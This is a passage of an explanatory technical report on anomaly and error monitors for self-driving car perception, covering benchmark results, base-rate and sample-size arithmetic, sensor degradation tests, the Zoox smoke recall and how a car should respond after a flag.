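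| PixOOD | 68.9 / 54.3% | 88.9 / 0.3% | 93.6 / 0.5% |

Methods have improved quickly. PEBAL (2022) has an AP of 49 on the Anomaly Track and 5 on the Obstacle Track in the same comparison. The newest method, *SAFe* (September 2026), reports the best results so far on the Obstacle Track. On the Anomaly Track, it has the highest AP among methods that build on large pretrained models.

The monitors' ranking depends heavily on the test. PixOOD is far ahead on Lost & Found but far behind on the Anomaly Track, where it has to flag more than half of the ordinary pixels to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. LARAD shows the opposite pattern. Mu and colleagues attribute its weaker result on Lost & Found to its use of the scene's layout, which makes it less sensitive to the very small, isolated obstacles common there.

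An average anomaly covers about 4% of the picture on the Anomaly Track but only about 0.1% on the Obstacle Track. The backgrounds also differ. Lost & Found used the Cityscapes camera set-up, so its backgrounds look familiar to a network trained on Cityscapes, while web photographs can come from any camera and any country. A monitor that flags everything unlike Cityscapes would do well on Lost & Found but raise many false alarms on web photographs, which might partly explain PixOOD's trouble. The Obstacle Track also scores only the road area, so false alarms on pavements and buildings don't count there.

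Pixel scores can also hide missed objects. Suppose a photograph contains a cow that covers 40,000 pixels and a brick that covers 400. A monitor that flags the whole cow and none of the brick has found 99% of the anomalous pixels but only half of the objects. Pixel scores don't show whether false alarms are clustered, either. If the road area contains 800,000 pixels, an FPR95 of 0.07% means 560 falsely flagged pixels per image. These are harmless if scattered, but together they form a phantom obstacle about 24 pixels square.

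Scores for whole objects are lower than scores for pixels. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an object-level F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false detections, of about 49 out of 100 on the Anomaly Track and 70 on the Obstacle Track. *OoDIS* (2024), a benchmark for separating individual anomalous objects, also found good pixel scores but moderate object scores. The object scores are more relevant to a planner, which has to avoid objects.

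### Buckets and chairs in lidar

Lidar should help, because a mattress reflects laser pulses even if no network has been trained to recognise it. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, tested this with a car carrying eight cameras and a high-resolution lidar. They recorded 68 staged sequences by placing objects such as a chair, a computer monitor or a surfboard on a quiet road and driving past at up to 50 km/h. They added two sequences with objects they came across in traffic, including a bucket on a highway. Annotators then labelled the individual lidar points.

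A scan contains around 100,000 points, and a few dozen of them belong to the unfamiliar object. Nekrasov and colleagues adapted five monitors designed for images and tested them on objects within 50 metres that had at least five points. The best, an ensemble of three networks, reached an average precision (AP) of 5.2, and it had to flag 58% of ordinary points to catch 95% of anomalous ones. RbA had an AP of 0.8 on the scans, compared with 90.9 on the photographs of the Anomaly Track.

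The monitor that uses the network's highest raw class score found the most objects, 26%, but the published figures imply that it also produced roughly 90 false objects for every real one. The ensemble found 17%, with about 12 false objects for every real one. An object counted as found only if the predicted points overlapped the true ones by at least half, so a car might detect a few more objects than these figures suggest. The networks often classified large objects as pedestrians or vehicles, and one labelled a chair "other-vehicle" with high certainty.

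These were simple baselines, and both lidar papers mentioned earlier have since tested newer methods on the same data. Sample size also affects the results. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an FPR95 of 37% for the same kind of ensemble on the 19 validation sequences, compared with 58% in the main results.

### Simulated elephants and painted walls

In *Why Researchers Are Making Self-Driving Cars Run Over Elephants*, an April 2026 article for Vice, Prada (2026) reported that "today's self-driving cars" do badly when an elephant crosses the street or a painted wall blocks it. The study behind the article, *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), tested research models in the driving simulator CARLA, not commercial cars. It used 100 pairs of short routes, each with a standard situation and a version with one change, such as an animal in place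 of a pedestrian. The road and traffic stay the same, so any difference in driving should come from that change.

On the changed routes, the success rates of seven learned driving models fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the standard routes. TransFuser++, the best model on the changed routes, dropped from 78.5% to 61.1%. A rule-based driver with direct access to the simulator's records still succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so the situations were solvable.

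The animals were among the milder problems. In scenarios that required slowing or stopping for an altered object, the four strongest models lost only about 7% on a combined score for driving quality and success. Two of these models tended to detect deer and zebras as pedestrians, apparently because of the animals' upright legs, but often misclassified or ignored pigs and crocodiles. Mistaking a zebra for a pedestrian still makes the car brake, but a benchmark for monitors would count the unflagged zebra as a miss.

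The same four models did much worse with obstacles. They scored between 11 and 23 out of 100 when unfamiliar objects blocked the lane, and their scores fell from around 100 to zero when there was a wall across the road. Most of the walls carried a full-size picture of a road, and one camera-based model correctly identified a car in the picture. TransFuser++ hit the wall too, even though it has lidar.

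*Fail2Drive* contains no monitor, so it gives no miss rate. It suggests that detecting the object is only part of the problem. One of the models, PlanT 2.0, receives the true position of every object from the simulator but still lost 25% of its combined score on the changed routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their conclusions to simulation, and Vice's wording goes well beyond those conclusions.

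### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is more basic than the choice of test. A network trained only to distinguish cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes either from a dog. Distance-based monitors check whether the features are unusual, and confidence-based monitors check whether the network is unsure which known label fits. Neither tests whether the object belongs to a new class.

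In a small demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, almost the same as guessing. For larger networks, they estimated how well any monitor could do with the available features by training a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real monitor has. On the hardest dataset, its AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with one of the largest vision models. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one can't.

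Another of their experiments may explain why rankings change. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions among the features raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, and engineers can't choose the right directions without knowing what the unfamiliar objects will be.

The usual remedies also have limits. Ensembles and similar methods measure uncertainty about the network's weights, which shrinks as the network sees more familiar data, even though the world still contains just as many unfamiliar objects. Another remedy is to add an "anything else" class, but how well it works depends on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles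 and cans as unfamiliar but often failed on hamsters and mice. They name autonomous driving as a field where each unfamiliar object is different.

There are few direct replies. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes its findings as complementary. It agrees that real monitors perform much worse than one with access to the unfamiliar data, but its corrected benchmark shows that a badly built test can cause part of the measured failure.

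The road results are a better objection. LARAD does very well on the Anomaly Track after training on invented anomalies, which by this argument should help it detect only similar ones. Road obstacles may have more in common than hamsters and bottles do, since they all stand where the road should be clear. LARAD's drop on Lost & Found suggests that this similarity is limited.

Arguably, a monitor should detect whether the primary network's output is wrong rather than whether the object is new. An evaluator can be trained on errors to do this, but the experiment with cups and skyscrapers suggests that it would mostly catch errors like those in its training data.

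Newer evidence from general photographs supports Li and colleagues. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detection methods on eight trained networks. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the best combination of method and network accepted 64% of the unfamiliar ones.

### Objects without a box

Missing boxes limit how many unfamiliar objects a box-level evaluator can catch:

P(caught) = P(boxed) × P(flagged | boxed)

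If the detector draws boxes around 60% of unfamiliar objects and the evaluator flags 95% of those, the car catches 57% of all unfamiliar objects. A perfect evaluator would raise this only to 60%.

In one case from *Fail2Drive*, an obstacle is clearly visible in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the model draws no box around it and drives into it. *OoDIS* found that object detectors, including newer open-vocabulary ones, had a "clear deficiency" in detecting anomalous objects in difficult conditions.

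Monitors that score pixels or lidar points don't depend on boxes, which is a good reason to prefer them here despite their weaker object-level scores. Software can also remove the road surface from a lidar scan and treat each remaining cluster of points as a possible object. Nekrasov and colleagues caution that this step is sensitive to its settings and loses many smaller objects.

### Ten objects in a million

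Suppose a car passes a million objects, of which ten are unfamiliar, and its monitor has a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 5%. On average it correctly flags 9.5 of the ten. It also flags 5% of the other 999,990, which is about 50,000. The probability that a flagged object is unfamiliar is then

9.5 / (9.5 + 49,999.5) ≈ 0.02%

or about one in 5,300. The monitor's AUROC could be close to 0.99 and this would still be the result, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar objects are. For the false flags to be no more numerous than the right ones, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%.

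Whether 50,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on the penalties. With the earlier values of 99 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, never flagging gives a total penalty of 990, while using this monitor gives about 50,000. The monitor is worth using only if a miss is more than about 5,300 times as harmful as a false alarm.

Combining several frames can greatly reduce both false alarms and misses. If the car acts only when the monitor flags an object in at least four of five frames, and errors in different frames are independent, the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.003%, or about 30 per million objects. The miss rate also falls, to 2.3%. At ten frames per second, five frames span 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 40 miles per hour travels about 7 metres.

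In practice, errors are rarely independent across frames. Tracking corrects errors caused by blur, a passing shadow or a brief obstruction well, because these may affect one frame and not the next, but it can't correct an error with a lasting cause. If 1% of a million familiar objects look odd enough to trigger a flag in every frame, 10,000 false flags remain however many frames the car combines. The monitor may also accept a zebra as a horse in every frame until the car reaches it, and a wall painted to look like a road will look like one in every frame.

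### How many trials are enough?

A monitor that misses nothing in a test may still have a substantial miss rate. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300 and p = 1%, this is about 5%. A test of 300 trials with no misses therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n trials with no misses is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. A single miss in 300 trials raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

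The trials have to be independent, and 300 frames of one mattress are closer to one trial than to 300. The STU test set has 51 sequences from six streets. Even if each sequence counted as one independent trial, detecting every object would establish only that a monitor's miss rate is below about 6%. This limit also applies only to the kinds of objects in the test, because the chairs and buckets that researchers buy for an experiment aren't a random sample of what falls off lorries.

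False alarm rates are easier to measure than catch rates, because ordinary driving provides huge numbers of familiar objects. To show that the false alarm rate is below 0.001%, a monitor must process about 300,000 independent familiar objects without a false alarm. If ten in every million objects are unfamiliar, a car must pass about 30 million objects to find 300 unfamiliar ones.

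## What happens when the sensors themselves are degraded?

Rain, glare, smoke and dirt can degrade the sensor data for objects that the primary network knows well. Unlike an unfamiliar object such as a mattress, a pedestrian in the rain has a correct label on the network's list, and the network often still chooses it. The evaluator therefore needs to catch the errors that rain causes without flagging every rainy image, which would reject many correct outputs.

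Degradation can go from harmless to harmful gradually. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles in three steps. A classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. The objects stayed the same, and there is no obvious step at which the images stop being familiar.

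### Flag unusual inputs or flag errors?

Researchers disagree about what a monitor should flag. Some want it to flag every input unlike the training data, because nobody has established how the primary network behaves there. Others want it to flag only the inputs on which the primary network is wrong. Guérin and colleagues take the second position and call the task out-of-model-scope detection. A network's scope is the set of inputs it handles correctly:

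D_f = {x : f(x) = the correct label for x}

If engineers retrain the primary network, the range of inputs it can handle changes, so the second network should flag different inputs, even though the same inputs are still unusual.

The brightness figures show that detecting unusual images can differ greatly from detecting the classifier's errors. In a set of 10,000 original images and 10,000 from the middle brightness step, the classifier gets about 630 of the originals and 4,480 of the brightened images wrong. A perfect detector of unusual images would flag all the brightened images and none of the originals. It would catch 88% of the errors, but 55% of its flags would be on images the classifier got right. If only one image in 100 were brightened, the same detector would catch less than 7% of all errors, because most would occur on ordinary images.

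Guérin and colleagues ran this comparison with two kinds of network and 27 sets of unusual images. Some sets contained unfamiliar classes, some contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and others contained images altered to mislead a network. Even for unfamiliar classes, a perfect detector of unusual images typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and it did worse on the other two kinds of images. The researchers also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on the task.

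A network in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out of the data used to define "normal" for one simple monitor raised the share of errors the monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

A related paper, Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, scores a monitor with three averages:

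- Safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- Residual hazard = safety with a perfect primary network − safety with the monitor
- Availability cost = mission progress without the monitor − mission progress with it

Their first experiment tested two monitors on normal and brightened photographs. One read features from the classifier, and the other read features from a separate network trained to compress and reconstruct images. The scores imply that the first monitor flagged about 23% of both the classifier's errors and its correct outputs, which is no better than flagging at random. The second monitor flagged 57% of the errors and 45% of the correct outputs. Neither would be much use in a car, but the separate network's features carried more information about the errors.

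The second experiment took place in the driving simulator CARLA. A pedestrian stepped out between parked cars, and an emergency braking system relied on a YOLOv5 detector to find her. The monitor checked each image for low contrast and looked for boxes that appeared too suddenly to be plausible. Guerin and colleagues ran the scene 53 times with 12 kinds of disturbance, including smoke, rain, sun flare and noise. The detector still found the pedestrian in one smoky image but missed her in an image with sun flare.

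When scored frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the detection errors and reduced availability by only 0.065. Its results were much worse when it was scored on accidents. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs ended in a collision. The monitor prevented half of these collisions but reduced availability by 80%.

The gap arises partly because a single flag stopped the car for the rest of the run. Each run lasted 220 frames, so even a low false alarm rate per frame could end most runs early. A real car could slow down or set off again, so the 80% is probably too pessimistic.

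More recent work tends to define the monitor's task as flagging errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts this definition, partly because the training data itself usually contains examples that the network gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also argues that unusualness is at best a rough proxy for error.

As Guérin and colleagues point out, the same monitor can be scored on how well it detects either errors or departures from normal images, and errors are the better basis because they endanger the car. The best counterargument is that engineers have plenty of normal images but rarely have examples of failures in every condition a car will meet. This is a good reason to build a monitor that looks for departures from normal images, but it doesn't justify scoring the monitor on how well it finds them.

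### Harmless noise and silent failures

When sensors are degraded, a monitor can flag noise that doesn't affect the primary network, or it can miss a failure because the noise has also removed the evidence it needs. If fog hides a pedestrian, for example, a box-level evaluator has no box to score for that pedestrian, and the detector may assign high confidence to the few boxes that remain.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, identify a further cause of silence. Training teaches a detector to recognise a car whether or not the image is blurred, so its features tend to lose information about the blur. Their monitor runs a separate branch alongside the detector and trains it to keep that information:

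1. The software takes two different clean photographs and applies the same random sequence of degradations to both, such as blur followed by compression.
2. Training moves the branch's outputs for these two images closer together and pushes apart the outputs for images with different degradations. The branch therefore learns to represent the damage rather than the scene.
3. The software averages the outputs for clean training images to get a reference point.
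4. In use, the score is one minus the cosine similarity between a new image's output and the reference point. Engineers set the flagging threshold from clean images, according to the false alarm rate they can accept.

The researchers tested the new monitor on everyday photographs with simulated noise, blur, weather and compression at five levels of severity. At the mildest level, the detector's confidence scores separated clean from degraded images with an AUROC of 52.9, barely better than guessing. Mahalanobis distance reached 62.9 and the monitor 88.6. At the most severe level, the confidence scores reached 77.7, Mahalanobis distance 74.6 and the monitor 97.1. Without retraining, the monitor reached an AUROC of 94.2 on KITTI driving images at the mildest level.

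Real weather was harder for monitors than simulated damage. On one set of road images, the AUROC was 68.9 for heavy snow, 77.4 for dense fog and 78.8 for heavy rain. Adding simulated weather to the training raised these figures to 71.9, 81.5 and 86.7. Tests that use only simulated damage therefore probably overstate how well a monitor works.

This approach reduces silent failures but does little about harmless noise, because the score measures how far an image is from clean, not whether the detector is wrong. Three of the same researchers later address that problem in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026), which estimates how well a detector is working in the current conditions. They applied 17 kinds of degradation to labelled photographs and recorded an unchanged person detector's recall, precision and false alarms at every confidence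 threshold. They then trained a small network to predict the resulting curves from the detector's internal features for a single unlabelled image.

The best confidence threshold depended strongly on the degradation. It was about 0.27 for clean images but only 0.05 for heavily pixelated ones, where a detector with a fixed threshold of 0.27 discards many boxes it should keep. Letting the small network choose the threshold for each image raised the average F1 score from 0.641 to 0.660. This gain was small, but the best possible score with one fixed threshold per type of degradation was only 0.662.

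An evaluator could use such a prediction to flag an image only when the expected recall is too low for the situation, and let images with harmless noise pass. However, the prediction describes average performance in those conditions, so it can't show whether the detector has missed a particular pedestrian. The tests also used simulated damage to general photographs.

### What the corruption benchmarks measure

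Most benchmarks in this area test the primary network alone. Engineers take recorded drives, add artificial damage and measure how much the network's performance drops. RoboBEV does this for multi-camera systems with eight kinds of damage, and Robo3D does it for lidar.

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests detectors that combine the two sensors. It applies ten kinds of damage, each at three levels of severity, to nuScenes, a standard collection of city drives. Fog, for example, cuts visibility to 300, 150 and 50 metres. The table shows the percentage of its normal detection score that each of three detectors kept, averaged over the three levels.

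| Damage | CMT | TransFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness (camera) | 94.8 | 98.8 | 92.9 |
| Missing camera images | 97.4 | 98.5 | 84.2 |
| Fewer lidar beams | 78.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |
| Fog (both sensors) | 80.6 | 75.4 | 58.3 |
| Snow (both sensors) | 83.3 | 74.8 | 75.9 |
| Average of all ten kinds | 86.5 | 82.4 | 79.5 |

Damage to the cameras had little effect, mainly because these detectors depend heavily on lidar. TransFusion uses lidar alone to decide where to look for objects, and its score fell by more than a third when the lidar had fewer beams. DeepInteraction mixes the two signals early and gives them equal weight, so noise from either sensor can spread to the other. CMT keeps them more separate, and its training randomly removes one sensor at a time. Beemelmanns and colleagues think this helps, but they haven't isolated the effect.

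*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors on 16 kinds of damage, including simultaneous camera and lidar faults. Losing only some cameras or only some lidar echoes had little effect, but the two losses together substantially reduced performance. An evaluator that judged each sensor separately might have flagged neither fault.

In the same tests, detection scores were stable in fog at 300 and 150 metres of visibility but dropped sharply at 50 metres. A monitor that flags all fog would raise many unnecessary alarms in the lighter fog. Good performance on clean data also did not reliably predict robustness. Is-Fusion had the highest clean score of the six but kept only 62% of it on average, compared with 67% for CMT.

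Newer detectors cope better. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports an average precision of 68.5 across 20 kinds of damage, compared with 74.9 on clean data, and almost no loss when parts of the lidar data are missing. Snow remains a weakness because it degrades both sensors at once. But these results all come from simulated damage, and *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many tests on real weather use the same types of weather in training. Those tests don't measure how a detector handles conditions it wasn't trained on, such as smoke.

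Few benchmarks also test the monitor. *OCCUQ* (2025) adds an uncertainty estimate to a network that predicts which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, and tests both under five kinds of degradation. At the highest of three severity levels, the estimate separated snowy scenes from clean ones almost completely. As with brightness, though, recognising snow is easier than recognising the errors it causes.

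*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for networks that label every pixel of a street scene and assign a confidence to each label. The images included real fog, rain, snow and night scenes, simulated lens flare and raindrops, and unfamiliar objects. One score combined the accuracy of the labels with how well the confidence matched the errors, and the other measured how well low confidence picked out unfamiliar objects. Across nearly 100 submissions, the two scores were practically uncorrelated (−0.05).

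The winning team's experiments show that the two abilities can conflict. The team kept the large pretrained backbone but replaced the simple last layer with a more complex decoder, Mask2Former. To catch 95% of the pixels on unfamiliar objects, the simpler version had to flag 15.3% of ordinary pixels, while the Mask2Former version had to flag only 4.5%. But when the threshold was set to accept 95% of correctly labelled pixels, the Mask2Former version also accepted 63.6% of wrongly labelled ones, compared with 37.6% for the simpler version.

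A company that tested its monitor only on unfamiliar objects would have chosen the version that was worse at detecting its own mistakes, many of which occurred in rain, fog and glare. Two separate signals, one for unfamiliar objects and one for mistakes, may be better than a single score for both.

### When a second kind of sensor helps

A second sensor helps most when the same conditions don't degrade both. Lidar supplies its own light, so it hardly suffers in darkness that leaves a camera unable to see. Fog and snow scatter light, so they degrade both cameras and lidar. Radar uses much longer waves and is generally less affected, so it is a better check on the other two in bad weather.

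Adding a sensor doesn't always improve detection. *RAF* (2026) combines cameras, lidar and a radar that also measures height. In bad weather, adding lidar to one camera-radar system raised its average precision from 41.5 to 66.4. Adding a camera to lidar-radar systems consistently helped in normal weather but sometimes made the results worse in bad weather. A camera covered in snow still produces an image, and the network may treat the noise in it as evidence.

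The car therefore needs to estimate which sensor to trust, and an evaluator could do this. *SARFusion* (2026) estimates reliability for the whole scene, combines this with evidence about each object, and uses the camera, the lidar or both for that object. The two levels are useful because weather usually affects everything in view, while a blocked line of sight or a few missing lidar points may affect only one object, and the planner couldn't identify that object from a single flag for the whole image.

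Disagreement between sensors can also serve as a warning, but it adds false alarms, because sensors with slightly different timing or alignment will disagree about objects that both have measured correctly. In MultiCorrupt, alignment errors of one to three degrees in part of the data lowered the detectors' scores by 19% to 31%.

### The Zoox smoke recall

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. According to Zoox's recall report to NHTSA, nobody had closed off the scene with cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and firefighters afterward placed cones across two of the three lanes. The report mentions no injuries, and in it Zoox describes this as its only such event.

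Zoox told the regulator about the event on 25 June and filed the recall on 8 July. The recall covered 105 vehicles, the company's entire fleet according to CNA's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*. Their software, in use since 23 April, might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox took an interim measure to keep its cars away from active fires, and the recall report promised a software update as the remedy for every affected car on public roads. By 16 July, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) stated that Zoox had updated the software.

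On the day Zoox filed the recall, the head of NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. In the letter, the agency head called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The regulator planned to meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

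The incident shows the hazard, but it doesn't test a two-network monitor. The documents don't report what the perception network detected or whether anything raised a flag. Smoke also complicates the dispute over what to flag, because the car should have stayed out even if the network labelled every visible object correctly. An evaluator trained only on wrong labels might accept such a scene, but one that also learned from objects hidden in the smoke, or that measured visibility, could flag it.

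If emergency scenes are as common as the regulator's letter implies, developers can also collect examples and train the primary network to recognise smoke directly. This is likely to be more reliable than depending on an evaluator to flag the scene as unfamiliar.

### Planning for the worst reading within a bound

Sensor readings can also be wrong because someone has deliberately disturbed them. One defence is to choose actions that remain acceptable even if the reading is slightly off. IEEE Spectrum's *To Learn To Deal With Uncertainty, This AI Plays Pong* describes CARRL, an algorithm from MIT that works on top of an existing reinforcement learning system. Such a system often has a value network, which estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. CARRL considers every state within a chosen distance ε of the measured one and picks the action with the best worst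 case:

a* = the action a with the largest value of [minimum of Q(s, a) over all s within ε of the measured state]

Suppose a car measures a gap of 10 metres to an obstacle, and the reading could be wrong by one metre. Driving on is worth 3 if the gap really is 10 metres but −5 if it is 9. Braking is worth 1 in either case. A system that ignores the possible error drives on, whereas CARRL brakes. It does so whether the error comes from noise or from an attacker.

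The researchers tested it on the video game Pong and on simulated collision avoidance, and the system handled inaccurate readings better with it than without it. But when they set the assumed uncertainty too high in the collision test, the moving object avoided its goal as well as the obstacle.

The formula guarantees only that, if the true state lies within ε of the measured one, the value network's estimate for the chosen action will be at least as high as the calculated worst case. The car could still crash, because the value network's estimates may be wrong.

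An unfamiliar object usually lies outside the bound. A bound that allows each pixel's brightness to change by 2% covers faint noise, but heavy smoke or a mattress on an empty road changes thousands of pixels by far more. A bound wide enough to include the mattress would also include almost any other scene, so the worst case would nearly always be a collision. Even if the camera records the mattress perfectly, the value network may never have learned what value to assign to driving into one.

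## What should the car do after a flag, and does it drive more safely?

When an evaluator flags a mattress as unfamiliar, the planner still has to choose a speed and a path. It can slow down, leave more room, steer around the measured shape, stop, or ask a person for help. The industry term "minimal risk maneuver", listed in Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026), usually means bringing the car to a safe stop. Because unfamiliar objects are rare, most flags will be false, so the car's response should do little harm when nothing is wrong.

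### Half a second at 50 km/h

Slowing down is the mildest response, and its value depends on how early it starts. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, braking firmly at 6 m/s² takes about 16 metres. If the car first waits half a second to confirm the flag, it travels another 7 metres, for a total of 23.

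If a loose horse is standing 20 metres ahead, a car that brakes immediately stops 4 metres short of it, while one that waits half a second hits it at about 22 km/h. But waiting half a second lets the car combine five camera frames, which removes many false alarms.

The car can also brake gently while it checks. If it slows at 2 m/s² during the half second and then brakes firmly, it needs about 20.5 metres to stop and hits the horse at 9 km/h. Slowing earlier helps more. A car already down to 40 km/h can wait half a second and still stop within 16 metres, the same distance as a car at 50 km/h that doesn't wait.

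Gentle braking is also safer for the traffic behind. Suppose a driver is following one second behind at 50 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react, and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the robotaxi also brakes at 6 m/s², they collide with a speed difference of about 32 km/h. If the robotaxi brakes at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks only from 14 metres to about 10.5. A false flag does much less harm when the car brakes gently, so the best threshold for gentle braking is lower than the one for hard braking.

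Leaving more room around the object can be dangerous on a narrow street, where steering away from a mattress may take the car towards a cyclist or oncoming traffic.

### Needless braking

Robotaxis already brake hard without good reason. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) summarises an investigation into sudden, unexpected braking that led to rear-end collisions. Two of the collisions injured motorcyclists, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025). Zoox's recall covered 258 driving systems. In the recall notice, NHTSA (2025) says the car might brake hard when a motorcyclist approaches quickly from behind or when a cyclist enters a nearby crosswalk. Both are familiar road users, so the car can brake needlessly even when nothing unfamiliar is present. An evaluator that raised many false alarms would add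 another cause of needless braking.

Sudden braking and swerving can also injure the people inside the car. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 such injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025. Zoox test drivers said their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, at almost any speed, when the system wrongly detected something on the road. In another case, a Waymo car braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work, although the car may well have been right to brake.

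### Avoiding a shape without a name

A planner can avoid an object without labeling it by treating any space where lidar or radar detects something solid as blocked. In the Tempe crash, a planner that slowed for any large object near its path would not have had to wait for a stable label.

Zoox's robotaxi has a safeguard that may work this way. Zoox (2026) describes a collision checker that uses its own perception and algorithms to test the main system's planned path and can intervene if the path looks unsafe. *Zoox Perception Stack* (2026), a third-party compilation of public documents, calls the checker geometric, but Zoox's article doesn't specify the method.

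Shape can also mislead the car. A cloud of steam can reflect laser pulses much as a solid object does, and a plastic bag may look like a block of concrete, so the car may brake for something it could safely drive through. Labels also help the car predict movement. A bin and a crouching child may have similar shapes, but only the child is likely to run into the road.

### Stopping and asking for help

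Stopping is the safest choice if the car can't find a clear path, but a stopped car is itself an obstacle, and on a motorway it may be more dangerous than the object it stopped for. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) lists disrupted traffic and emergency services among the harms from Waymo's cars in San Francisco and Dallas. NHTSA (2026) warns in its notice about the Zoox smoke recall that driving on can also obstruct emergency crews.

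Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*, a tracker of filings with California's regulator, lists 935 driverless stoppage records and 50,433 driverless trip records for Zoox in the second quarter of 2026, or about one stoppage record for every 54 trips. Some of these stops may have been brief, and the counts don't separate perception problems from other causes.

A stopped car can request help from a remote operator. At Zoox, these operators can approve or suggest a route but don't drive the car, which remains responsible for all driving decisions. A person can recognise a mattress immediately, but getting an answer to the car takes time. A car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres in ten seconds, so it normally has to stop or slow to a very low speed before requesting help. Operators can also misjudge the scene, and their tools can fail. Zoox includes both possibilities in its risk estimate.

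False alarms also determine how many operators a fleet needs. If 105 cars each pass 10,000 objects a day and send an operator a request at every flag, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,050 unnecessary requests a day.

### Recording the scene

The car can also save the sensor data for retraining, as in Tesla's trigger network. The main danger is that the saved data will be biased, because false flags fill it with ordinary scenes and it never includes objects that the evaluator missed.

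Some evidence suggests that a network can learn efficiently from the images it classifies with the least certainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to name the shape of the track ahead of a racing car. In one experiment, they started with a few labelled images of each class and kept adding the most uncertain ones, in equal numbers from each class. With 140 images, the classifier was about 75% accurate, roughly the same as with the full training set. But they compared two kinds of network, not two ways of choosing images, so a random but balanced selection might have worked equally well.

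### A racing car that slows when unsure

Manchingal and colleagues also connected this classifier to a real car's speed control. Their car competes in a student racing event on a track marked with coloured cones. A small YOLO detector finds the cones in the camera image, and the software combines their positions with lidar data, builds a map and plans a path. The classifier runs alongside this software and uses only the camera. It sorts the track ahead into seven classes: straight, or an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right.

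The classifier is a random-set neural network, which can assign belief to groups of classes as well as to single ones. For example, it might give 0.6 to the pair "left-medium or left-hard", 0.3 to "left-hard" alone and 0.1 to "straight". Sharing the pair's belief equally gives 0.3 for left-medium, 0.6 for left-hard and 0.1 for straight. The software then calculates the entropy of these probabilities, which is about 1.3 bits, compared with a maximum of about 2.8 bits for seven classes.

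Below an entropy of 2.2, the car drives at the speed its planner requested. Between 2.2 and 2.6, the software reduces that speed in steps to 90%, 80% and then 60%, and at 2.6 it cuts the throttle. These thresholds are quite high. If the network split its probability evenly between four layouts, the entropy would be only 2.0, and the car would continue at full speed.

The researchers compared the random-set network with an ordinary neural network and a Bayesian one, which represents uncertainty about its own weights. The random-set network classified 75.5% of 184 test images correctly, against 67.9% for the ordinary network and 56.5% for the Bayesian one. Its entropy was clearly higher on 268 deliberately confusing images, which showed fallen cones, randomly placed cones or unclear turns, than on ordinary images. Most of its mistakes confused similar turns, such as easy and medium, but some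 mistakes had low entropy and so would not have slowed the car.

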